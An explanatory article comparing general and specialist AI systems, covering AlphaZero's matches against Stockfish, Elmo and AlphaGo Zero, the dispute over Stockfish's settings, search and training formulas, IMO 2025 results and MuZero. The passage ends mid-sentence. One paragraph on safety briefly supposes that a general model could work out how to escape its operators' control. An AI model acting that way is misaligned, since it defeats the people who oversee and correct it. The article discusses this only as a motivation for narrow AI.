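# General AI systems overtaking specialist ones, from AlphaZero to the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and what this means for narrow AI

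## What counts as a general system, a specialist system and staying competitive

Researchers call an AI system specialist, or narrow, if it does a single job. A chess engine plays chess, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. A general system can do many jobs. One algorithm can learn many games, and one language model can draft letters, write code and answer questions about tax. In several well-known contests of the past decade, general systems have matched or beaten specialists at the specialists' own tasks.

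The leading chess program has not always been a specialist. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess from only the rules, beat the leading chess engine, Stockfish, by 155 wins to 6 in a 1,000-game match, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero*. Stockfish, a specialist, now leads again. In 2026 it won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known contest between chess programs, for the twelfth season in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

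Mathematics seems to have gone the other way. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth 42 points in total. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof is a formal prover that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and people had to translate the problems for it by hand. A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, read the problems in plain English, wrote its proofs in ordinary prose and scored 35, a gold-medal result. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model also reached gold that summer without a formal language. Formal proofs were no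 longer necessary for gold, but a system that used them could still get there. The system in *Aristotle* (2025), which combines informal reasoning with checking in Lean, also reached gold level on the 2025 problems.

### How these systems learn and search

A neural network is a very long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A chess position goes in as numbers, and other numbers come out. Training begins with random parameters. A computer compares each output with the correct one, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

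In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a score, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. AlphaZero got its scores by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and a forecast of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training brings the forecast closer to the actual result of the game. It also raises the probabilities of the moves that came out best after looking ahead, which tend to be better than the network's first guesses. The improved network then guides a better look ahead, which produces better moves to learn from. In chess, this cycle ran for 44 million games in about nine hours.

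This looking ahead is called tree search. Each move allows many replies, and the tree of continuations soon grows too large for any computer to search fully, so a program must decide what to skip. Traditional chess engines use alpha-beta search, which assumes that both sides choose their best move and drops a line once it is provably worse than one already found. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored the positions at the ends of its lines by adding up features chosen by people, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs simulated continuations, concentrates on moves to which the network gives a high probability, and averages the forecasts. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. The method isn't specific to chess, and AlphaProof searches in a similar way, with proof steps in place of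 moves.

A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The text includes textbooks, program code and court judgments, and predicting it well takes some grasp of their subjects, which is why one model can be useful in so many fields. Developers then train the model further. For a reasoning model, this includes reinforcement learning that rewards good answers at the end of a long written chain of thought. The 2025 version of Gemini also followed several lines of thought in parallel and combined them.

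To compare players of games, researchers mostly use the Elo scale. A rating difference of d points predicts the stronger player's average score per game, where a draw counts as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players have an expected score of 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. The formula can also convert a score into a lead. Stockfish won its 2026 final by 59 points to 41, and a score of 0.59 corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo. AlphaZero's 2018 match, which included 839 draws, gives a lead of about 52. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 44 points for version 19, released in September 2026, over version 18. These figures aren't exactly comparable, because Elo ranks players only within one pool and under one set of conditions, and frequent draws shrink the gaps. Still, a rival can make up a lead of this size in a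 release or two.

### Three things called general

AlphaZero is a general learning algorithm, but it is trained afresh for each task and each resulting network is a specialist. In 2018 Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero "a single system" that had taught itself three games, which is true of the method. According to the 2017 preprint, the team trained "a separate instance" for each game, producing three different networks. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi, or Japanese chess, cannot play Go well.

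A general model does many tasks with one set of parameters, without being retrained between them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction, sorting definitions of artificial general intelligence into those about AI that can learn to do tasks and those about AI that can do them without further training.

People also use "general" for a general model that has been adapted for a particular job with special instructions, tools or extra training. "Adapted general model" is a better name. The version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was one. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) say that the team trained it further on theorem-proving data, gave it access to a curated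 collection of good solutions, and added hints on how to approach IMO problems to its instructions. How far its result counts as a win for general models depends on how much those additions raised its score, and the announcement gives no score without them.

A rough way to place a system is to ask what somebody would have to redo before it could take on a new task.

| System | What it does | What a new task would require | Place on the scale |
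|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Chess | Rebuilding nearly everything | Specialist system |
| AlphaFold | Protein structure | A new design and new data | Specialist system |
| AlphaProof | Proofs in Lean | A new formal language and new training problems | Specialist system made from general parts |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi or Go, one network for each | The rules of the new game and a new training run | General algorithm |
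| MuZero, AlphaZero's successor | Board games and Atari video games, one network for each | A new training run, but no rulebook for the search | General algorithm |
| Gemini at the 2025 IMO | Olympiad proofs | New hints and example solutions, perhaps more training | Adapted general model |
| A current language model in everyday use | Writing, coding, answering questions | A different request | General model |

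A couple of these placements are arguable. AlphaProof combines a pre-trained language model with the AlphaZero algorithm, and Google DeepMind used a fine-tuned Gemini to translate about a million practice problems into Lean. These components are highly general. But the finished system can only prove or disprove formal statements, and during the contest it kept training on variations of the problems it was trying to solve, which is an extreme form of specialisation.

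Stockfish, the specialist at the top of chess, is hard to classify because it has learned a good deal from descendants of AlphaZero's general algorithm. It now scores positions with a small neural network, which its developers train on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. Stockfish's titles are therefore poor evidence that hand-written chess knowledge beats learning.

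Even AlphaZero is general only across tasks with exact rules, no hidden information and a clear result at the end. Goldfeder and colleagues cite it as a "general" method that succeeds by exploiting strong structure in a family of tasks, which seems fair.

### Competitive at what

"Competitive" is just as imprecise. Most headlines concern performance, meaning which system does best at a given task (Stockfish, in chess), regardless of expense.

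The computation, money and human effort needed to reach a given level are a separate matter. In 2017 AlphaZero's training used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks, which few organisations could have assembled. Anyone can run Stockfish on a laptop, although volunteers donate a lot of computing to its development. At the 2024 Olympiad, the specialist systems needed human translators and up to three days for a single problem, whereas Gemini finished within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit in 2025. That saved labour and time, but it is unclear whether it saved computation, since Gemini pursued many solutions at once and neither announcement gives a total.

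Systems can also compete on range, the number of different tasks that one system, or all of a developer's systems together, can cover. A firm that wants help with contracts, code and customer complaints may well prefer one general model that is decent at all three to a set of excellent specialists. For most small tasks, nobody has built a specialist.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to favour specialists. They argue that users will neglect models that are too costly, unreliable or inaccurate for the work, and that a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should beat one that spreads the same capacity over many. Even if specialists performed better and cost less, their developer could still lose customers to a system that covers more tasks, unless the developer could produce new specialists quickly. Goldfeder and colleagues do measure progress by the speed of learning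 new tasks.

Much of the interest in whether specialist systems can stay competitive comes from concerns about safety. A chess engine deals only with the board, so it cannot write a fraudulent email or work out how to escape its operators' control, and people can test it on the one thing it does. A general model has many abilities besides the one its user wanted, and some of them may be dangerous. Some people therefore hope that developers will take a narrow-AI path, building only specialist systems, and that the world could have the new medicines and proofs without those other abilities. That hope matters less if specialists cannot compete, because a company or country that held back would fall behind those that did not, and general systems would still be built, by the people least worried about them. If specialists can keep up, a developer gives up little by forgoing general models, and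 others might be willing to do the same.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

A match between two programs is the most direct test of which performs better. However, the result applies only to those versions, on that hardware and with those time limits, and the organiser is often the maker of one of the programs, as DeepMind was in 2018. Championship records are better evidence because an outside organiser sets the conditions, developers enter their latest versions, and the contest is repeated within months. But engines borrow so much from one another that it is rarely clear from a title why the winner won. Removal experiments are more useful for finding causes. Researchers remove one piece of built-in knowledge, such as human example games or the rules, then retrain the system and see whether it gets worse.

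Exams such as the Olympiad have independent graders and human scores for comparison, but few problems. Each IMO problem is worth seven points, so one problem can decide the colour of a medal, and the 2025 problems differed from those of 2024. The organisers confirmed that Gemini's answers were complete and correct, but Luong and Lockhart note that this review did not cover the system or process that produced them. Benchmark comparisons in programming, medicine and other fields use far more questions and are the best guide to a system's range. However, the people who run them seldom put equal effort into the general and specialist systems, and the questions may have been in a model's training data.

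Theoretical arguments are the only evidence about tasks that nobody has tried yet, and so about whether to expect general systems to keep overtaking specialists. There are respectable arguments on both sides. Methods that can use more computation have tended to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept. But for any fixed amount of computation, using all of it on one task should give better results on that task than dividing it among many.

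## AlphaZero's matches against specialist programs for chess, shogi and Go

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's own previous Go program. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported the main results in *Science* in December 2018. Their preprint from a year earlier had described shorter matches under different conditions, which caused a long argument.

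### How a chess engine worked in 2017

AlphaZero faced Stockfish 8, the 2016 version, which scored positions by adding up hand-written features. According to the preprint by Silver and colleagues, the developers weighted these features partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning. This sum takes almost no time to compute, but it goes badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just captured a rook and Black is about to capture the queen, a count of the pieces puts White a rook ahead. Stockfish therefore played out pending captures and checks before adding up the score.

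Alpha-beta search saves work by dropping moves early. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps it half a pawn ahead whatever the opponent does. If it then finds that the opponent has a reply to another move that levels the game, it can drop that move at once, because the opponent would choose that reply or a better one. This saves the most work when the engine looks at good moves first, so much of Stockfish's code was for guessing which moves those were. Other shortcuts relied on knowledge of chess. In one, the engine tried skipping its own turn. If its position remained excellent, it abandoned the line, because a sensible opponent would have avoided it.

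A hash table stored the positions the engine had already searched, in case another order of moves led to them again. An engine could also consult an opening book for the first moves of a game, and a tablebase, which lists the best move in every position with six or fewer pieces. Elmo used a similar design for shogi, which is harder for computers than chess because the board is larger and players can return captured pieces to it as their own.

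Before AlphaZero, researchers had tried to replace hand-written scoring of positions with neural networks. Giraffe, which learned from self-play, played like an international master, and DeepChess, which learned from human games, played like a strong grandmaster. Both kept alpha-beta search, and neither could compete with faster engines that used hand-written scores. AlphaZero combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which had also done badly in earlier chess programs.

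Silver and colleagues suggest why combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search worked. A network's forecasts are sometimes badly wrong. Alpha-beta search passes the best single score up the tree, so it tends to pass the worst errors up too. Monte Carlo tree search averages many forecasts, so errors tend to cancel. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because Stockfish now does very well with a small network inside an alpha-beta search.

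### AlphaZero's network and search

The whole of AlphaZero's learned knowledge of a game sits in one function:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, and the network outputs p, the move probabilities, and v, the forecast of the result. In chess, s is a set of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Each of the last eight positions fills 14 grids, one for each type of piece on each side and two for repetitions. The other seven grids hold the side to move, castling rights and move counts. The output p covers 4,672 conceivable moves, 73 for each square of the board, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero.

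Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide by the developers of Leela Chess Zero, breaks the search into a loop of three steps. The program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, has the network evaluate that position, and carries the value back up to every move on the path. For each move a in a position s, it stores the number of visits N(s,a), the average value Q(s,a) of the positions that followed, and the network's original probability P(s,a). On the way down it always takes the move with the highest value of

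Q(s,a) + C(s) · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) is the number of visits to the position itself. Q rewards moves that have turned out well so far. The other term rewards moves that the network likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as their visits mount up. C(s) sets the balance between the two. Straka (2020), in *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, a university lecture, gives it as

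C(s) = log((1 + N(s) + 19,652) / 19,652) + 1.25

and remarks that DeepMind published no experiments in support of these constants. C(s) is about 1.29 after 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero ran for each move in training, and about 5.2 after a million, so a long search keeps returning to the alternatives. This turned out to matter. Lc0 (2018) had been using a fixed value in Leela, and reported that in long searches the program tended to settle on one move and never switch.

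### One move, from the board to the update

Suppose AlphaZero is playing White in a training game and has run 100 simulations from the starting position. The numbers below are invented, and the example is limited to three possible moves for simplicity: e4 (the king's pawn), d4 (the queen's pawn) and Nf3 (a knight).

| Move | Probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Exploration term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
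| e4 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| d4 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Nf3 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The next simulation tries Nf3, which has the lowest probability and the lowest average but has had few visits. The simulation continues through Black's replies by the same rule, with the values reversed for Black, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network gives that position a value of, say, 0.44 for White. Nf3 now has six visits and an average of 0.09, its sum rises to 0.27, and the next simulation tries it again. If the value had been poor, the search would have gone back to e4.

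After 800 simulations, e4 might have 480 visits, Nf3 240 and d4 80. Their shares of the total, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, are together called π. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In training, it picks at random in proportion to π for each side's first 15 moves, to get varied games. The *Science* paper implies that it did this for whole games, but co-author Matthew Lai confirmed in the TalkChess forum thread *Alphazero news* (matthewlai, 2018) that the randomness stopped after those 15 moves.

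The game goes on to its end, and the result z is +1 if White wins. The program then has two targets for the starting position, z for the forecast and π for the probabilities, and training lowers this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

If the network forecast 0.1 and White won, the squared error is 0.81. The middle term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. Here it is 1.12, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if p matched π exactly. The last term, in which θ stands for all the network's parameters and c is a small constant, 0.0001, discourages very large parameters. The update slightly raises the probability the network gives to Nf3, slightly lowers the probability it gives to d4, and slightly raises its forecast for White.

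A single game is weak evidence to learn from, so each training step averaged over 4,096 positions drawn from the latest million games. AlphaZero took 700,000 such steps each for chess, shogi and Go. Self-play always used the latest version of the network.

### The 2018 results

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Approximate lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | 52 |
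| Shogi | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games | 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | Won 61% of games | 78 |

AlphaZero's lead in chess corresponds to a score of 57.45%. This somewhat understates its superiority because of draws. It won 96% of the 161 decisive games. The shogi figure counts every game AlphaZero did not win as a loss.

The Go match differed from the others because AlphaZero's opponent, AlphaGo Zero, had also learned from self-play. AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board to get eight times as much data from each game. AlphaZero gave up that advantage, because chess and shogi lack the symmetry, and still won. Silver and colleagues called AlphaGo Zero "the strongest Go player known" in their announcement, but the version AlphaZero played had trained for three days, while another had trained for 40.

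Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish searched about a thousand times as many positions per second as AlphaZero, and Elmo about 400 times as many. AlphaZero also played matches with less time than its opponents. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time, searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of its time, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com report (Pete, 2018). Against Elmo, AlphaZero won 46% of games with a hundredth of the time.

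AlphaZero was weakest when speed mattered. Lai wrote that it often lost to "crazy and amazing tactics" that it was too slow to find. In one published game from a set opening, Stockfish beat it in 22 moves.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours on chess, about 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go. In games played at one second a move, it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after two. Training was this quick because 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, played the training games in parallel. On the four TPUs AlphaZero used in its matches, playing those training games would have taken about 15 months for chess and more than 40 years for Go.

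### The argument over Stockfish's settings

The main matches in the 2017 preprint were 100 games each, at one minute a move. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, a lead of 100 Elo. It beat Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws, and AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. In 1,200 more games against Stockfish, played from popular human openings, AlphaZero won 290 and lost 24.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the chess result "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. He said that Stockfish has a lot of code for recognising critical moments and spending extra time on them, which was useless at a fixed minute per move. He also objected that the version was a year old, ran on more processor threads than its developers had ever tested properly, and had far too small a hash table. The Register's *Checkmate*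 (2017) repeated the objection to the fixed time per move, and Chess for All Ages (2018) listed the lack of an opening book and endgame tablebases among the complaints. The preprint's account of the match settings doesn't mention an opening book or tablebases.

The hash table matters partly because Stockfish's threads share their findings through it. A contributor to *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, another TalkChess thread, calculated that at 70 million positions a second and ten bytes each, Stockfish was overwriting its one gigabyte roughly every second. In January 2018 Laskos, in *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, tried to measure the effect on a home computer. With its hash memory restricted to a similar degree, Stockfish performed 43 Elo worse over 1,000 games against a copy of itself.

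As a stand-in for AlphaZero, Laskos also used a copy of Stockfish with four times the thinking time. It beat an ordinary copy by 19 wins to 1, with 20 draws. When the ordinary copy got an opening book, tablebases and control of its own clock, the result was 3 to 2, with 35 draws. These changes clearly helped the ordinary copy, although forty games is a small sample, the book was designed to beat Stockfish, and Laskos expected smaller effects on DeepMind's faster hardware.

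For the *Science* paper, DeepMind copied Stockfish's configuration from the final of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship.

| Setting | 2017 main match | 2018 main match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processor threads | 64 | 44, on 44 cores |
| Hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | Not mentioned | Yes |
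| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |

The clock now favoured Stockfish if anything, since AlphaZero spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. AlphaZero still won under these fair conditions, but its lead fell from 100 Elo to 52, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. The critics were probably right that the old settings had exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage. Romstad had predicted more draws, although longer thinking time tends to produce them anyway.

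The main match still used Stockfish 8. In separate matches, AlphaZero also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a variant with a strong opening book. AlphaZero varied its opening moves at random in the games against the opening book to avoid repeating games. The book led to fewer draws, as Stockfish won more often with White and AlphaZero won more often with Black.

#### Openings and repeated games

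Laskos accepted the hardware but objected to the openings. If two programs always start from the same position and mostly repeat themselves, 1,000 games provide much less evidence than they seem to. If the programs never varied their play, 2,000 games would be the same two games repeated a thousand times. Laskos trusted only the match that began from the championship's varied set of openings. In the 100 published games from that match, AlphaZero won 17, lost 8 and drew 75, a lead of 31 Elo. If the two programs were equally strong, one of them would lead by at least that much by luck about one time in ten.

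Lai replied that many championship openings give one side a large advantage, which hides differences in strength. If White is winning from the start in every game, two players who swap colours will finish level even if one is much better. DeepMind had also started games from the 12 most popular human openings, and AlphaZero won from all of them. Another forum member estimated from the charts in *Science* that AlphaZero scored about 57.5% from the normal start, 59.5% from human openings and 57% from championship openings. If those estimates are right, the choice of opening made little difference.

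Outsiders could not settle the matter by playing more games because DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Lai said that the program was too closely tied to Google's systems to release, and that the published pseudocode was what mattered. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, thought the newly released Stockfish 10 might do better, and Laskos guessed that it was already slightly stronger than the version of AlphaZero in the paper.

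### Whether unlike hardware can be compared

Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster, complained in 2017 that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. His complaint confuses training with play. In the matches, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, and Stockfish had far more processor cores than any laptop. Romstad's objection is harder to answer, because the programs did run on different kinds of hardware, which he called a comparison of "apples to orangutans".

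Silver and colleagues ran each program on the hardware it was designed for. Stockfish can't use TPUs, and AlphaZero gains little from ordinary processors. AlphaZero's machine also had 44 cores, but according to Lai most of them were idle.

Whether that was fair depends on what is held equal. Stockfish searched a thousand times as many positions per second, but AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each one, and its machine was far ahead in raw arithmetic. The two machines may have been close in price. Silver and colleagues say that one of these TPUs was roughly as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card on general sale, and a participant in *Alphazero news* put both machines at around $20,000.

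Leela's followers had the same problem and invented a number for it, the "Leela ratio". *Interessanter Blog-Artikel*, a post on a German computer-chess forum, gives the formula:

Leela ratio = 875 × (Leela's positions per second) / (Stockfish's positions per second)

The 875 in the Leela ratio comes from the 2017 match, in which Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000. A ratio of 1 therefore means that the two programs' search speeds are in the same proportion as in AlphaZero's match. This is useful for describing a test but doesn't show whether the match was fair. Dietrich Kappe, who devised the ratio, agreed with that criticism and explained in *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"* (2019) that it was a naive formula, meant to discourage people from matching Leela on a fast graphics card against Stockfish on a single processor.

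The matches at unequal times are more helpful for judging whether hardware explains AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish 8. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of the time, which is much like running on a machine a tenth as fast. Hardware could therefore account for the victory only if AlphaZero's machine was worth more than ten of Stockfish's, which is arguable on raw arithmetic speed but hard to believe on price.

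Stockfish had nothing comparable to AlphaZero's training hardware. Romstad called the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading for this reason. He worried that hobbyists would never be able to afford such methods, though he thought a network of volunteers might manage it. The matches showed that a general algorithm with a very large training budget could produce a stronger player, but not that this was the cheaper way to get one.

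### What remained specific to each game

AlphaZero used the same learning method, the same search and almost the same network design for all three games. A few things differed.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids that describe a position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Exploration noise setting, α | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
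| Maximum length of a training game | 512 moves | 512 moves | 722 moves |

The rules were the largest piece of knowledge built into AlphaZero. It used them to work out which positions a move could lead to, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. A year after the AlphaZero paper appeared in *Science*, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which matched AlphaZero without being given the rules.

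People also had to choose how to write positions and moves as numbers. These choices followed from the rules and required no understanding of good play. The exact format doesn't seem to have mattered much either. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grids of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost the same.

Exploration noise keeps the search from ignoring moves that the network rates poorly. At the start of each search in training, AlphaZero mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. The setting α controls how evenly the noise spreads over the moves, and DeepMind made it smaller for games with more legal moves. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment at each training step. In chess and shogi it began at 0.2 and dropped tenfold after 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000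 steps, while in Go it began at 0.02, according to the settings Lai posted in *Alphazero news*.

A weak shogi player who knew the rules could have supplied nearly all the knowledge of the game that AlphaZero was given, but could not have written Elmo, the specialist shogi program. DeepMind had tuned AlphaZero's search settings on Go for AlphaGo Zero, and they worked in chess and shogi without retuning.

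### One algorithm, three networks

A match of this kind can show that a method works. AlphaZero's developers gave it no chess strategy, and it beat an engine built on decades of it. The same method also beat a specialist engine in shogi, so the result doesn't depend on some peculiarity of chess. Repeated training runs reached similar strength, which rules out a lucky run. But a match result alone can't show how much the network, the search and the 5,000 chips each contributed.

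The matches also can't show that one general model would beat specialists, because AlphaZero used a separate network for each game. They didn't test whether a single network could play all three games as well as the separate networks did, or whether knowing chess would help a network learn shogi. Testing this would have required training one network on all three games and playing it against the same opponents.

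In the 2018 announcement, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind called AlphaZero an important step towards flexible systems, but acknowledged that AI systems often failed on "even slightly modified tasks". AlphaZero beat Stockfish, yet it was narrow enough that a developer committed to building only narrow AI could have built it.

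## MuZero and the step-by-step removal of built-in knowledge

AlphaZero belongs to a series of DeepMind programs, each with less built-in knowledge than the one before. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games that AlphaGo had learned from, AlphaZero dropped methods that work only in Go, and MuZero looked ahead without using the rules. In DeepMind's published tests, each new program did at least as well as its predecessor.

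| Program | Human games | Help specific to Go | Rules in the search | Result against earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Hand-made features, rollouts, symmetries | Yes | Rated 595 Elo above the 2015 version |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | The same | Yes | Rated 1,119 Elo above AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | Symmetries, tuned search settings | Yes | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and, after longer training, Master 89–11 |
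| AlphaZero (2017) | No | Almost none | Yes | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero (2019) | No | Almost none | No | Level with AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly ahead in Go |

### Removing the human games

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, had one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. The move network learned to imitate experts, then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Lee also judged positions by rollouts, which Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe in *AlphaGo Zero* as fast, random games. AlphaGo Zero used no rollouts, hand-made features or human examples. It began with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat AlphaGo Lee in all 100 games. It used four TPUs, compared with AlphaGo Lee's 48.

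The 100–0 score is poor evidence about the effect of training on human games, because DeepMind had also improved the network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) measured those improvements separately. A newer network design added over 600 Elo, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. To isolate the effect of the human games, the researchers trained a network of the new design to predict experts' moves. It predicted 60% of the moves correctly and was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours.

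That test compares self-play with pure imitation, so it doesn't show whether a program that starts from human games and then plays itself would end up better or worse. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used AlphaGo Zero's learning method and search but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. Human games were clearly unnecessary and may even have made Master weaker.

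Starting without human knowledge made AlphaGo Zero slow to learn ladders, which are long chases that can cross the whole board. Ladders are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

### Removing the symmetries and the tuning

AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board to multiply its training data. It also rotated or reflected positions at random during its search, which averaged out some of the network's errors. AlphaZero did neither, and it dropped the requirement that a new network beat the old one in 55% of games before producing training data. DeepMind also stopped tuning the search separately for each game.

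This step is the least well tested of the three, because AlphaZero played only the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In a footnote to their preprint, Silver and colleagues say that they ultimately trained AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master for about a hundred times as long as AlphaZero needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee, and that they did not repeat that longer training. The best version of AlphaGo Zero might still have been stronger than AlphaZero.

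### How MuZero looks ahead without the rules

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules. MuZero's search replaces them with three learned functions, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* defines as follows:

representation: s⁰ = h(observations)

dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns what MuZero has observed, such as recent boards or screen images, into a large block of numbers called the hidden state, s⁰, where the raised number counts imagined steps. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action a and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward r. Like AlphaZero's network, the prediction function f gives move probabilities p and a forecast v.

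Suppose MuZero is playing Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The scores here are invented. From the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions, h computes s⁰, which consists of 256 grids of six by six numbers. The search tries "left". From s⁰ and "left", g predicts a reward of 10 points, for a dot, and produces s¹. The search then tries "up", and g predicts 50 points and produces s². From s², f forecasts another 300 points. In this simulation, moving left is worth

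10 + 0.997 × 50 + 0.997² × 300 ≈ 358

The factor 0.997 makes later points count for slightly less. The search includes 358 in its average for "left" and starts again from s⁰. After 50 such simulations, none of which advance the actual game, MuZero chooses a real action according to how often the search visited each one.

MuZero chooses which actions to explore in much the same way as AlphaZero, with one adjustment. AlphaZero's forecasts always lie between −1 and 1, but an Atari score can be any size. MuZero therefore rescales the average value of each action so that the lowest value found in the search so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Otherwise, researchers would have to supply the range of scores for each game, which would be a form of built-in knowledge.

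Chess awards no points during play, so g only has to produce the next hidden state. If White's queen takes a rook, AlphaZero applies the rules and removes the rook from its board. MuZero's search has no board, so g has to change the numbers in the hidden state to make f's forecast and suggested moves suit a position without the rook.

#### Why the hidden state need not look like the board

MuZero's training checks only the predicted moves, values and rewards, and never compares the hidden state with the real position. The network can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect those predictions, such as scenery in an Atari game, and store the rest in any form. For this reason, *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) classifies MuZero as a planning-oriented world model rather than one that must reconstruct what it observes. Earlier systems that learned to predict whole screens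 used much of their capacity on irrelevant detail and did badly at Atari.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) investigated what the hidden states contain by training small versions of MuZero with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go on a nine-by-nine board and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves and were blurry after 20. They were worse in Atari games, and the ball in Breakout disappeared. Adding the decoder made little difference to playing strength overall. But training with the decoder rewarded the network for keeping a picture of the board, so an ordinary MuZero may keep less of one.

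The learned model is also less accurate for actions that MuZero would not currently choose, according to *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). This is a problem because search is meant to find actions better than the current choice. Guei and colleagues found that planning could make up for many of the model's errors, although very large searches sometimes weakened play.

### Training on five imagined steps

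To train the three functions together, the computer picks a moment t from a stored game and applies h once. It then feeds the next five actions that MuZero really took through g, one after another, and compares the predictions with what happened. The supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* gives the loss, which for K = 5 steps is

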